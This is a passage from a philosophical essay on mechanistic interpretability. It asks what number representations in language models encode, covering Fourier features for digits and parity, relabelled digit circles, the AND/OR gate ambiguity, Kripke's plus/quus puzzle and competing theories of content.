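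Hacohen and Vishne argue that the vehicle is the whole population, since no smaller group of neurons carries the information. But a direction in activity space is as physical as a neuron's firing rate. In their example, a third cell with equal connections from both neurons would respond to *n*₁ + *n*₂, and so only to motion. Transformer layers read directions in the same way.

For numbers, the rule separates some variables better than others. Size and last digit can vary almost independently, since 37 and 47 end in the same digit while 37 and 38 are nearly the same size. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, found that a model can also get either one wrong without the other. They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter model GPT-2-XL until it got 99.7 percent of additions right. They then measured how much each layer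 raised or lowered the score of every possible answer, split this pattern into waves, and removed either the slow or the fast ones.

| Waves removed | Accuracy | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% | |
| Slow waves, from the MLPs | 35.9% | Multiples of 10, such as 10, 50 or 100 |
| Fast waves, from the attention layers | 78.4% | Less than 6 |

The model still got the last digit right without the slow waves, and still got the approximate size right without the fast ones. This is good evidence that separate parts of the activations encode the last digit and the approximate size, at least for the answer to a sum.

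The rule is less helpful for the units digit and its residues mod 2 (parity) and mod 5. We can change either residue while holding the other fixed, so the two could have distinct effects. But we can't change the units digit without changing at least one residue. If each residue has its own vehicle, the digit can't have a third one that varies independently of them.

It can also be unclear what the vehicle is. In *The Vehicle Indeterminacy Problem*, Mace points out that even for a single neuron, the vehicle could be individual spikes, a sequence of spikes or the firing rate. To show that a vehicle is real, researchers need to find it again in another brain or with another tool. But two patterns of activity never match exactly, so researchers average and smooth them until they count as the same, much as we count "cat" and "CAT" as the same word. Mace thinks this is good scientific practice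 but poor evidence that the vehicles are real, because the smoothing may remove details the brain relies on or merge patterns the brain keeps separate.

Network researchers can record every activation exactly, which removes some of these difficulties. They still have to decide which directions belong to the vehicle, and the visible circles may be a poor guide. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) used distributed alignment search to find directions that affect a model's numerical answers, then ranked them by how closely they line up with the Fourier circles. It compared Llama-3.1-8B with Gemma4-12B-it, a newer model from Google:

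| Intervention | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Patching the 11 directions closest to the circles | 84% of the full effect | 23% of the full effect |
| Patching the remaining directions | Little effect (5 directions) | 7% of the full effect (11 directions) |
| Moving the circles directly | Intended answer in 52% of cases | Intended answer in about 5%, near chance |

In Gemma, the full effect appeared only when both groups of directions changed together. So although Gemma's representations of numbers are also periodic, its circles are not a vehicle on their own, and we can't count its vehicles by counting circles.

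### One number, or one variable for each readout?

Alternatively, the helix might represent only the number itself. The number 37 is odd and ends in 7, but a state that represents 37 needn't represent these facts separately. Hacohen and Vishne accept this logic, since they hold that a representation of *X* and *Y* together is not a representation of *X*. This reading would satisfy their demand for exclusivity without giving researchers any role.

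This content explains too little. If the state represents only 37, then 38 and 47 are both wrong answers, and we have no reason to expect one more than the other. Yet Zhou and colleagues found that 93 percent of GPT-J's wrong sums were off by a multiple of 10. The figure was 73 percent for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, and 100 percent for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. To explain these errors, we have to mention the last digit as well as the number.

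When parts of a representation can fail separately, it seems better to say what each part represents for the readout that uses it. For example, Claude does addition using separate paths for approximate size and last digit. These paths operate whether or not anyone is studying them, so the readouts determine which variables are represented, independently of researchers.

This reply requires separate readouts, which networks don't always have. In GPT-2-XL, the MLP in layer 33 mainly favours answers with the right parity, while the attention in layer 40 mainly contributes waves of periods 5 and 10. In Llama, Feucht and colleagues traced addition to 28 neurons in layer 18, which fall into separate clusters for different periods. Both models therefore write the periods separately. But GPT-2-XL chooses the answer with the highest final score, and each score is the sum of all the layers' contributions,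 so the periods share one readout.

### The harmonics of a single digit

A violin string that plays one note also vibrates at two, three and more times that note's frequency. These extra vibrations are called harmonics, and we normally hear all of them together as a single note. A variable that repeats every ten numbers has harmonics too. Over the whole numbers, any such variable is a constant plus waves with periods

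10, 10/2 = 5, 10/3, 10/4 = 5/2 and 10/5 = 2

Faster waves are redundant because they take the same values as slower ones at whole numbers. The constant and the wave of period 2 need one coefficient each, and the other four waves need two each, for a total of ten coefficients, exactly enough for ten digits.

How strong each wave is depends on the variable and on how the code arranges its values. For simple codes we can calculate each period's share of the variance:

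| Code | 10 | 5 | 10/3 | 5/2 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units digit, as a quantity from 0 to 9 | 63% | 18% | 9% | 7% | 3% |
| Units digit, as ten equally distant points | 22% | 22% | 22% | 22% | 11% |
| Residue mod 5, as five equally distant points | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Parity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Each of the codes for the units digit has components of periods 5 and 2. Peaks at these periods may be harmonics of a single code for the digit, so they don't show that a network encodes the residue mod 5 or parity as a separate variable.

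The table also shows that the two residues can't produce a peak at period 10 if the network simply adds a code for one to a code for the other. For whole numbers,

cos(2π*a*/10) = cos(π*a*) × cos(4π*a*/5)

The first factor on the right depends only on parity and the second only on the residue mod 5. The wave of period 10 is their product, so it depends on how the two residues combine. The wave of period 10/3 is also a product of this kind. A helix with a circle of period 10 is therefore more than a pair of independent codes, one for each residue.

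Fu and colleagues instead measure total power, which for period 10 covers all five periods in the table and so includes their totals for periods 5 and 2. Subtracting those two totals leaves the power at periods 10 and 10/3, which measures how much the vectors depend on the combination of residues. This remainder would be more informative than the height of any single peak.

Published spectra contain some of the extra harmonics. Zhou and colleagues found peaks at periods 10, 5, 5/2 and 2 in GPT-2-XL's number embeddings. The same four periods stood out in the later layers' contributions to the answer scores in GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and Phi-2. When they fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on multiplication instead of addition, a peak near 10/3 also appeared. Kantamneni and Tegmark name only periods 10, 5 and 2 for GPT-J's number vectors after the first layer.

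A peak at 5/2 without one at 10/3 is a poor match for the two simple digit codes, in which 10/3 is at least as strong. It fits better with a code that represents the residue mod 5, with harmonics at periods 5 and 5/2, alongside parity and a separate circle of ten. It could also reflect how often people write multiples of 5, since a variable that marks those multiples has only the same two periods. The evidence is weak in any case, because researchers usually label only the largest peaks and could leave a smaller one at 10/3 unlabelled.

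### Why one digit might need three waves

Adding harmonics can make a single digit easier to read. Suppose the readout gives each digit *r* a score that depends on how far it is from the number *a*:

score(*r*) = cos(2π(*a* − *r*)/10) + cos(2π(*a* − *r*)/5) + cos(π(*a* − *r*))

The right digit should get the highest score. This table compares the formula with a score that uses only the wave of period 10:

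| Steps from the right digit | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Period 10 alone | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |
| Periods 10, 5 and 2 | 3 | 0.12 | 0.50 | −2.12 | 0.50 | −1 |

With period 10 alone, the neighbouring digits score almost as high as the right one. With all three periods, the right digit scores 3 and no other digit scores more than 0.5. The distance between a digit's position in the code and that of the nearest other digit also grows from 0.62 to 2.24, so the code tolerates about 3.6 times as much noise in each coordinate. Part of this gain comes from the longer vector. If we shrink the three components to keep the vector's original length, the code still tolerates about twice as much noise as with period 10 alone.

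GPT-2-XL's final scores work in a similar way. When it adds 15 and 93, the five strongest waves together peak at the correct answer, 108. When Zhou and colleagues kept only the wave of period 520, which rises and falls once over the whole range of answers, the model was wrong about 97 percent of the time, though its answers clustered around the right one. With only the wave of period 2, its answer had the right parity 99.6 percent of the time.

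The last result fits both readings. A parity readout could use the wave of period 2. But when the model scores complete answers, the same wave helps distinguish 108 from 107 and 109, as a harmonic of a digit code would.

### Flipping parity and nothing else

We could learn more by putting the components into combinations that no number produces. For example, a number that ends in 7 is odd and has residue 2 mod 5. If we reverse its parity component and leave everything else unchanged, a readout that uses only parity and the residue mod 5 should give 2, the only even digit with that residue.

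A readout that adds all three waves should respond differently, because the circle of period 10 still has the position for 7. In the formula above, no digit now gets the full score of 3:

| Change to the code for 7 | Position on the circle of period 10 | Parity | Highest-scoring digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | Odd | 7, with a score of 3 |
| Reverse parity | 7 | Even | 6 and 8, with 2.12 each |
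| Turn the circle of period 10 halfway | 2 | Odd | 1 and 3, with 2.12 each |
| Do both | 2 | Even | 2, with a score of 3 |

The position on the period-5 circle stays the same throughout, because 2 and 7 are at the same point on it. If reversing parity alone changes the answer from 7 to 2, the readout is using the residues as separate variables. If the answer becomes 6, 8 or uncertain, the components are parts of one code.

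The test assumes that all three components count equally. If parity counts less than about 0.44 times as much as each of the others, 7 still scores highest after the reversal. A readout that adds all three waves can also produce 2 if the circle of period 5 counts more than about 2.6 times as much as the circle of period 10. A researcher would therefore first have to measure how strongly the readout responds to each component. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the components of GPT-J's helix get larger as the period gets longer, so parity may have little influence there.

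The third row may help explain why Levy and Geva's digit flips often landed near the intended number but seldom exactly on it. Moving the units digit to the opposite side of its circle should also reverse parity. If the edit turned only the circle of period 10, the parity component kept its old value, and the formula predicts an answer one step away from the intended digit. This is an inference from the formula, not a reported finding. The directions they edited may have included some of the parity component, and other copies of the number in the model could also have weakened the effect.

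The same thing could happen with the tens digit. Adding 50 to a number moves it halfway round a circle of period 100, but also two and a half times round a circle of period 20, and Feucht and colleagues recovered both periods in Llama-3.1-8B. Their interventions avoid a mismatch between circles by moving several at once to the positions for a single target number. They still had to make the circles ten times their original size, and they suggest that these components alone may not fully override the rest of the computation.

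The parity test has to use activations that no actual number would produce, because no actual number can separate the digit from the residues. The model's response to them might therefore be an accident. A researcher could reduce that risk by repeating the test with all ten digits and several tasks, including one that requires only deciding whether a number is odd. If reversing parity changed the answer on that task but led to confused sums, one readout would be using the parity component as a separate variable while another used it as part of a digit code.

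## If two ascriptions fit all the evidence, is there a fact about which is right?

The parity test can separate a digit code from two residue codes because they should lead to different answers. Some pairs of labels never do. Suppose a network stores last digits on a circle, but puts the digit *d* at 3*d* × 36° instead of *d* × 36°. In steps of 36°, the digits then come in this order:

0, 7, 4, 1, 8, 5, 2, 9, 6, 3

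The network can still add by adding angles. The digit 7 is at 36° and 8 is at 144°. These add up to 180°, the position of 5, which is the last digit of 15.

We could say that a position on this circle encodes the last digit of a number, or equally that it encodes the last digit of three times the number. For 37, the first label is 7 and the second is 1, because 3 × 37 = 111. The tripled digits also add up correctly. For 7 and 8 they are 1 and 4, which sum to 5, and for 7 + 8 = 15 the tripled digit is also 5, because 3 × 15 = 45.

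This is a relabelling, a systematic renaming of values that leaves an operation unchanged. Addition of last digits allows four of them, which multiply every digit by 1, 3, 7 or 9 and keep the last digit of the result. Multiplying by 2 would not work, because 1 and 6 would both become 2. Other facts about the network could narrow down the four:

| Fact about the network | Multipliers that fit |
|---|---|
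| It adds by adding angles | 1, 3, 7 and 9 |
| Neighbours on the circle have consecutive values | 3 and 7 |
| It multiplies numbers by multiplying the values | 1 |
| Counting one more object adds 1 to the value | 1 |

The neighbours of 7 on this circle are 0 and 4. The tripled digit of 7 is 1, and those of its neighbours are 0 and 2. If a small disturbance usually turned 7 into 0 or 4, the network's errors would support the tripled digit for the same reason. Multiplying by 7 fits equally well because it gives the same order in the opposite direction, so each digit keeps the same neighbours.

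Multiplication and counting instead favour the plain digit, as would a link to words or quantities. For example, a researcher could patch the position at 36° into a prompt that asks for a certain number of stars. If the model printed seven stars, the plain digit would be the natural label, and if it printed one, the tripled digit would be. The shape of the code and its wider use could therefore favour different labels.

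Someone who thinks the manifold encodes the tripled digit could accept all of this evidence. Under that label, the network follows a clumsier multiplication rule, taking seven times the product of the two values, and it prints seven stars when the value is 1. If we rename the values and adjust every rule to match, all the predictions stay the same, so the evidence can make one label much simpler to use but cannot refute such a relabelling.

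The units digit and the pair of residues mod 2 and mod 5 are even harder to separate, because multiplication still follows a simple rule under both. For example, 7 × 8 = 56, which has units digit 6. The pairs for 7 and 8 are (1, 2) and (0, 3), and multiplying the first entries mod 2 and the second entries mod 5 gives (0, 1), the pair for 6.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) follows the philosopher W. V. Quine in using "underdetermination" for cases where incompatible explanations fit all the available evidence equally well. More evidence might still show which explanation is right. In a case of indeterminacy, by contrast, several labels would still fit even if we knew every fact about the network, its history and its surroundings.

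### Relabelled circles in trained networks

The circle above is the Fourier component of period 10/3, since each step from one number to the next moves 108° around it. A peak near this period appeared in GPT-2-XL after fine-tuning on multiplication.

Such circles are common in small networks that learn addition mod *n*. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that each neuron follows a wave whose frequency *f* is the number of cycles it completes over the *n* values. To compare neurons, they rename the values so that every wave has frequency 1. When *f* and *n* share no factor, neighbours on the neuron's circle differ by a step *s* for which *f* × *s* leaves remainder 1 when divided by *n*. For *f* = 3 and *n* = 10, the step is 7, as in the order above.

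After this renaming, neurons from different kinds of network look alike, and McCracken and colleagues argue that the networks all use versions of one algorithm. But each frequency needs its own renaming, so a network with several frequencies gives us no reason to treat any one of the resulting orders as the true order of the numbers.

The task does not favour a frequency either. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that when the modulus is an odd prime, a network can add correctly with any choice of non-zero frequencies if it is wide enough and its waves have random phases. In the trained networks of *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026), each neuron settled on one frequency, and the neurons spread almost evenly over all the available frequencies.

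A network can learn the complete addition table mod 59 from 59 arbitrary symbols. If we rename every symbol *a* as 3*a*, the table still contains the same sums. This works for any multiplier from 1 to 58, so without the makers' notes, no one could work out from the training data or the network which symbol stands for 1. There seems to be no fact about which one does, unless the makers' intentions count. A language model is different because its training text also uses "1" in lists, prices and recipes, which helps show what it stands for.

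### One gate, two functions

Relabelling can also change which function a device seems to compute. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, describe an electronic gate with two inputs. Its output voltage is high when both inputs are high, and low otherwise. Nothing in the gate favours taking high voltage rather than low voltage to mean "true". If high voltage means "true", the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes AND. If low voltage means "true", the output is true when at least one input is, so the same gate computes OR.

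A gate that reverses its input avoids this problem because it computes NOT under both readings. But only one in 65,536 functions of five true-or-false inputs stays the same when we swap true and false. Addition of last digits also survives a relabeling. If we triple every digit mod 10, the values change but the function is still addition mod 10.

Devices with continuous signals have the same ambiguity. One that adds two voltages also multiplies two numbers, if the voltages stand for the numbers' logarithms. A neuron that helps locusts escape from approaching objects seems to work this way. It combines how large the object appears to the locust with how fast that apparent size grows. Biologists who compared addition with multiplication found that addition did not fit the neuron's firing rates. Further work suggested that the neuron's branches compress their input roughly as a logarithm does,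 a central zone adds the results, and the place where the neuron fires reverses the logarithm, so the neuron as a whole multiplies.

Fresco and colleagues point out that this research removed an underdetermination but left an indeterminacy. We now know what the whole neuron does, but the central zone on its own still fits both descriptions, multiplication and addition. The parts around it "tap off" multiplication, and other surroundings could tap off addition. The same argument could be applied to those surroundings, and Fresco and colleagues accept that in some cases the best answer may be relative, namely that this part computes one function given that its surroundings compute another.

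### Plus or quus?

In 1982 the philosopher Saul Kripke raised a related doubt in a book on Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57, and someone asks you for 68 plus 57. You answer 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" you have always meant another function, quus:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both functions, so what makes 125 the right answer and not 5?

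We can at least ask a network for 68 + 57. To that extent, quus is like addition mod 1000 or mod 1111, which fitted the same training sums but differed on new ones. But every network has a maximum input length, and some quus-like function differs from addition only on longer inputs. A deeper problem is that even if the network answered 5, we would still need to know whether it had added wrongly or "quadded" correctly.

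Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, apply the puzzle to language models. One reply is that a speaker is disposed to answer 125, but the sceptic can ask what makes this a disposition to add, since the past evidence also fits a disposition to quadd. Kripke's own answer appeals to a community that corrects its members. A model taking a test has no such community, only a fixed list of answers. Barman, Naim and Asher conclude that good scores on a finite set of new cases do not establish that a model has learned a rule, and that researchers should test whether it can form a rule and keep applying it.

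They did this with ten open models. In one test, a model read a word problem, wrote a formula for it such as (*a* − *b* − *c*) × *d*, and used its own formula on a second problem with the same structure. Two models that solved the second problems directly about equally well differed much more when they had to use the formula, and both did far worse when the numbers were larger and more awkward:

| Model | Direct answer | Own formula | Own formula, extreme numbers |
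|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 91.6% | 86.9% | 43.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.2% | 72.0% | 30.4% |

In another test, the researchers gave the models a rule for adding column by column and asked them to write out every step. As the numbers grew from 5 to 35 digits, the share of correct sums fell from 90 to 39 percent for Qwen3-32B and from 82 to 0 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. Qwen3-32B wrote out the steps correctly for only 24 of its 90 correct five-digit sums.

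Barman and colleagues infer that the models have not mastered abstraction or recursion. The falling scores are weak evidence for this, because a system that follows a rule but sometimes slips will also do worse on longer sums. If Qwen3-32B slipped on 2.6 percent of steps, it would get about 88 percent of five-digit sums and 40 percent of 35-digit sums right, which is close to its actual scores. Llama's scores fall too steeply for that explanation. The incorrect records are better evidence that the models reached their answers in some other way. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026. Even a perfect score would, by the paper's argument, be compatible with some version of quus.

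### How many explanations fit one network?

Language models are too large for anyone to list every explanation that fits them, so Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks with only a few neurons per layer. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that reproduce its behaviour on their own, and found 85 that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate such as AND or OR. Each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations on average, or more than 45,000 in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons whose states matched an algorithm's under every intervention. They found 159 perfect matches,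 including some for each algorithm.

These totals exclude interpretations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1, because the researchers always gave the value 1 to the larger range of activations. In slightly larger networks, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one.

Some of these explanations are compatible. If two circuits can each do the job alone, both descriptions are true. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found signs of such redundancy in small language models. A typical question took two steps, from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and from Simba to the answer, Scar. Patching 12 neurons with their values from a simpler question usually made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching all 12 changed the preferred answer,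 patching either of two subsets with no neuron in common also changed it. This was more common when the model had been unsure of its original answer.

The different gate interpretations of a single circuit are more worrying, because the researchers already had every weight and activation, so more data about that network would not help. A stricter standard might help. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of a network's states and to justify leaving any part out. They doubt that choosing the simplest explanation would be enough. They also consider the pragmatic view that several explanations are acceptable if each lets us predict and control the network.

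### The case for a single variable

A realist holds that a network's inputs, wider use and history together fix a single variable that the manifold encodes. Addition alone allows four labels for the digit circle, but a language model also multiplies, counts, compares prices and numbers the items in lists. If one code serves all these purposes, the circle supports the realist view, because only the plain digit gives every operation its usual rule. Experiments by Méloux and colleagues also support it. When they trained a network on several logic gates at once, it had significantly fewer valid interpretations, although the decline levelled off after four gates.

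The realist can also reply that the threatened regress ends at the network's inputs and outputs. A researcher may reinterpret the parts around a code as freely as the code itself, but if the model prints the characters "125", relabelling its activations doesn't change that output.

This argument assumes that the different tasks share a code. If a model adds with one circle and counts with another, counting cannot determine what the first circle encodes. The argument also assumes that a simpler set of rules is more likely to be true, which is reasonable when two theories make different predictions but harder to justify when they make identical ones.

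### Content as a gloss

Frances Egan draws the opposite conclusion. She thinks a theory of the mind explains an ability by giving the mathematical function a system computes, the steps it takes to compute it, and how its states usually vary with things outside it. She regards content as a gloss that scientists add for their own purposes. In *Brains Blog precis of Deflating Mental Representation*, Egan (2026) denies that any special relation connects a state with what it is about, and holds that the same state could have had a different content or none.

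This view is persuasive for the digit circle. We can predict every answer by describing which position each token leads to, how later layers add the angles, and which token each resulting position produces. Saying that the positions represent last digits adds no further predictions, though it helps a reader see why the mechanism is good at arithmetic. In her *Author's Reply to Mace and Roskies*, Egan adds that scientists want theories to hold even where a particular gloss would not apply. The last-digit gloss would not apply, for instance, if the same circle controlled a ten-position dial, as it could.

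Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, object that scientists rely on content to find the vehicles, so content belongs in the theory. Scientists do need some label to find a vehicle, but it doesn't have to be the right one. Researchers who fit the number helix begin with numbers, but a regression on the plain digit with period 10/3 uses exactly the same waves as a regression on the tripled digit with period 10, so both find the same plane.

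Shagrir raises a more serious difficulty in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*. Egan treats the function as a fact and the content as a gloss, but the gate's function is itself unsettled. If we need content to decide between AND and OR, then the computation is partly a gloss too. Shagrir notes that Egan has yet to say how she would deal with such cases. *Troubles with mathematical contents* also argues that the mathematical contents in her account are not determinate enough. Her view therefore works better for the relabelled digits, where all four labels give addition mod 10, than for the gate.

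### A reply from face recognition

By Egan's standards, content belongs in a theory only if it is essential, meaning that changing it would change the system, and naturalistic, meaning that something other than the scientist's convenience determines it. In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience* (*Philosophy of Science*, 2025), Heemskerk accepts these standards and argues that content sometimes meets them.

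The article's example is a 2017 study by Chang and Tsao of cells in macaque brains that respond to faces. The researchers described each face with 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin colour and texture. Each cell in effect multiplies these numbers by its own set of 50 weights and adds up the results, an operation called a dot product. Most cells in one region respond to shape, and most in another respond to appearance. Because both kinds compute a dot product, Heemskerk argues that their content is what distinguishes them.

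To show that this content is essential, Heemskerk imagines that faces become flat and each starts to make a sound instead, and that the shape cells come to respond to the sounds. The system has then changed, because the animal either can no longer recognise faces or recognises them by a different method.

On this account, content is naturalistic because the brain limits it. A cell's content can include only what earlier stages can detect and later stages can decode. This excludes contrived contents such as "grue" (green if seen before 2040 and blue if seen later), which a visual system without a clock cannot detect.

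Egan could answer that a dot product with different weights is a different function. Heemskerk replies that mathematics alone can't explain why a cell has its particular weights, and that we have to mention the features of faces they correspond to. That is true, but Egan's theory already includes regular connections between internal states and the outside world. The example shows that we need those connections to explain face recognition, but it is less clear that we also need content. Chang and Tsao also mainly showed what researchers can decode from the cells, and Heemskerk grants that further tests are needed to determine whether the brain decodes the same information.

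For numbers, these limits would rule out a variable that equals the last digit until 2040 and 0 afterwards, at least in a network that never learns the date. They cannot distinguish the last digit of a number from the last digit of three times that number, because a network needs the same abilities to detect and decode both. Heemskerk would accept this, since the article treats any remaining indeterminacy as harmless if both descriptions pick out the same feature of the world.

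### A class of equivalent labels

That concession leads to a middle view, on which the facts determine a class of equivalent labels for what a manifold encodes, but not a single label within it. Choosing a label from the class is a convention, like choosing Celsius or Fahrenheit. We still have to discover which class is correct, just as we have to measure whether it is 20 °C or 30 °C.

Errors provide a good argument for this view. A state that means "ends in 7" is wrong about a number in exactly the same cases as a state that means "its triple ends in 1", so the choice between them can't affect what counts as a mistake, which was the main thing theories of content needed to explain. The class also doesn't turn the content into a disjunction, because all its labels are correct in the same cases.

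In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat two interpretations of a model as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent. This lets them estimate whether two models share an interpretation without first stating what it is.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides an example from language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The researchers extracted 75 circuits for copying a token from earlier in a text, using common tokens for some and rare tokens for others. The circuits had different connections, but those found with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and in all models except the smallest, a shared core achieved at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance. They conclude that the search method picks one circuit from a class of equivalent ones. The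 same tests can also detect different mechanisms, as they did in small networks that the researchers trained to use two.

Fresco and colleagues object to settling for an answer such as "AND or OR", because it says less than either answer alone and could end an investigation too soon. Biologists who had settled for "addition or multiplication" would not have found out how the locust's neuron works. This is a good reason to keep looking for evidence that distinguishes between the ascriptions in a class, but it does not show that every class must shrink to a single label. Deciding which differences matter is harder. The plain and tripled digits are equivalent for a readout that only adds, but not for one that also multiplies, at least in the simplicity of their rules. The class therefore depends on which uses of the code we include.

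### Missing evidence or no fact?

With this distinction, we can sort the main examples:

| Rival labels | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Characters used or characters remaining, at one line width | Underdetermined, then settled | Other line widths separated them |
| A plain sum or a twelve-step cycle, for months | Underdetermined, then settled | Patching into ordinary addition gave plain sums |
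| Addition, or addition mod 1000 or 1111 | Underdetermined | Larger sums would give different answers |
| One digit code or two residue codes | Underdetermined | Reversing parity alone could separate them |
| Which symbol is 1, in a network that learned only addition mod 59 | Indeterminate | Renaming leaves the training data unchanged |
| AND or OR, for a gate on its own | Indeterminate | Both readings fit everything the gate does |

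The units digit and the pair of residues appear in the table only as codes, which a network could use in different ways. If we knew exactly how every readout uses each part of the helix, there would be no further fact about the network to determine whether the helix *really* encodes the digit or the pair. On the middle view, the two labels would then belong to one class, and the choice between them would be a matter of wording.

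Even if two ascriptions fit all the evidence collected so far, there may still be a fact about which is right. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, discuss an experiment in which researchers changed a model's internal state from one described as "even numbers are rewarded" to one described as "even numbers are penalized". The model's answers changed accordingly. The researchers took the state to be a belief, but Šekrst and Geld note that an instruction or a tendency to give certain answers would have had the same effect. These readings may well differ in other tests, such as whether the state changes when the model receives contrary evidence. This is therefore probably a case of underdetermination, in which there is a fact about which reading is right but the existing evidence doesn't settle it.

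The frog that snaps at flies fits neither category well. Even if biologists knew everything about its eyes, diet and evolution, Millikan and Neander would still disagree about whether the frog's brain state means food or something small, dark and moving, because they disagree about what determines a state's content. If one of them is right about that, the frog's state may have a determinate content.
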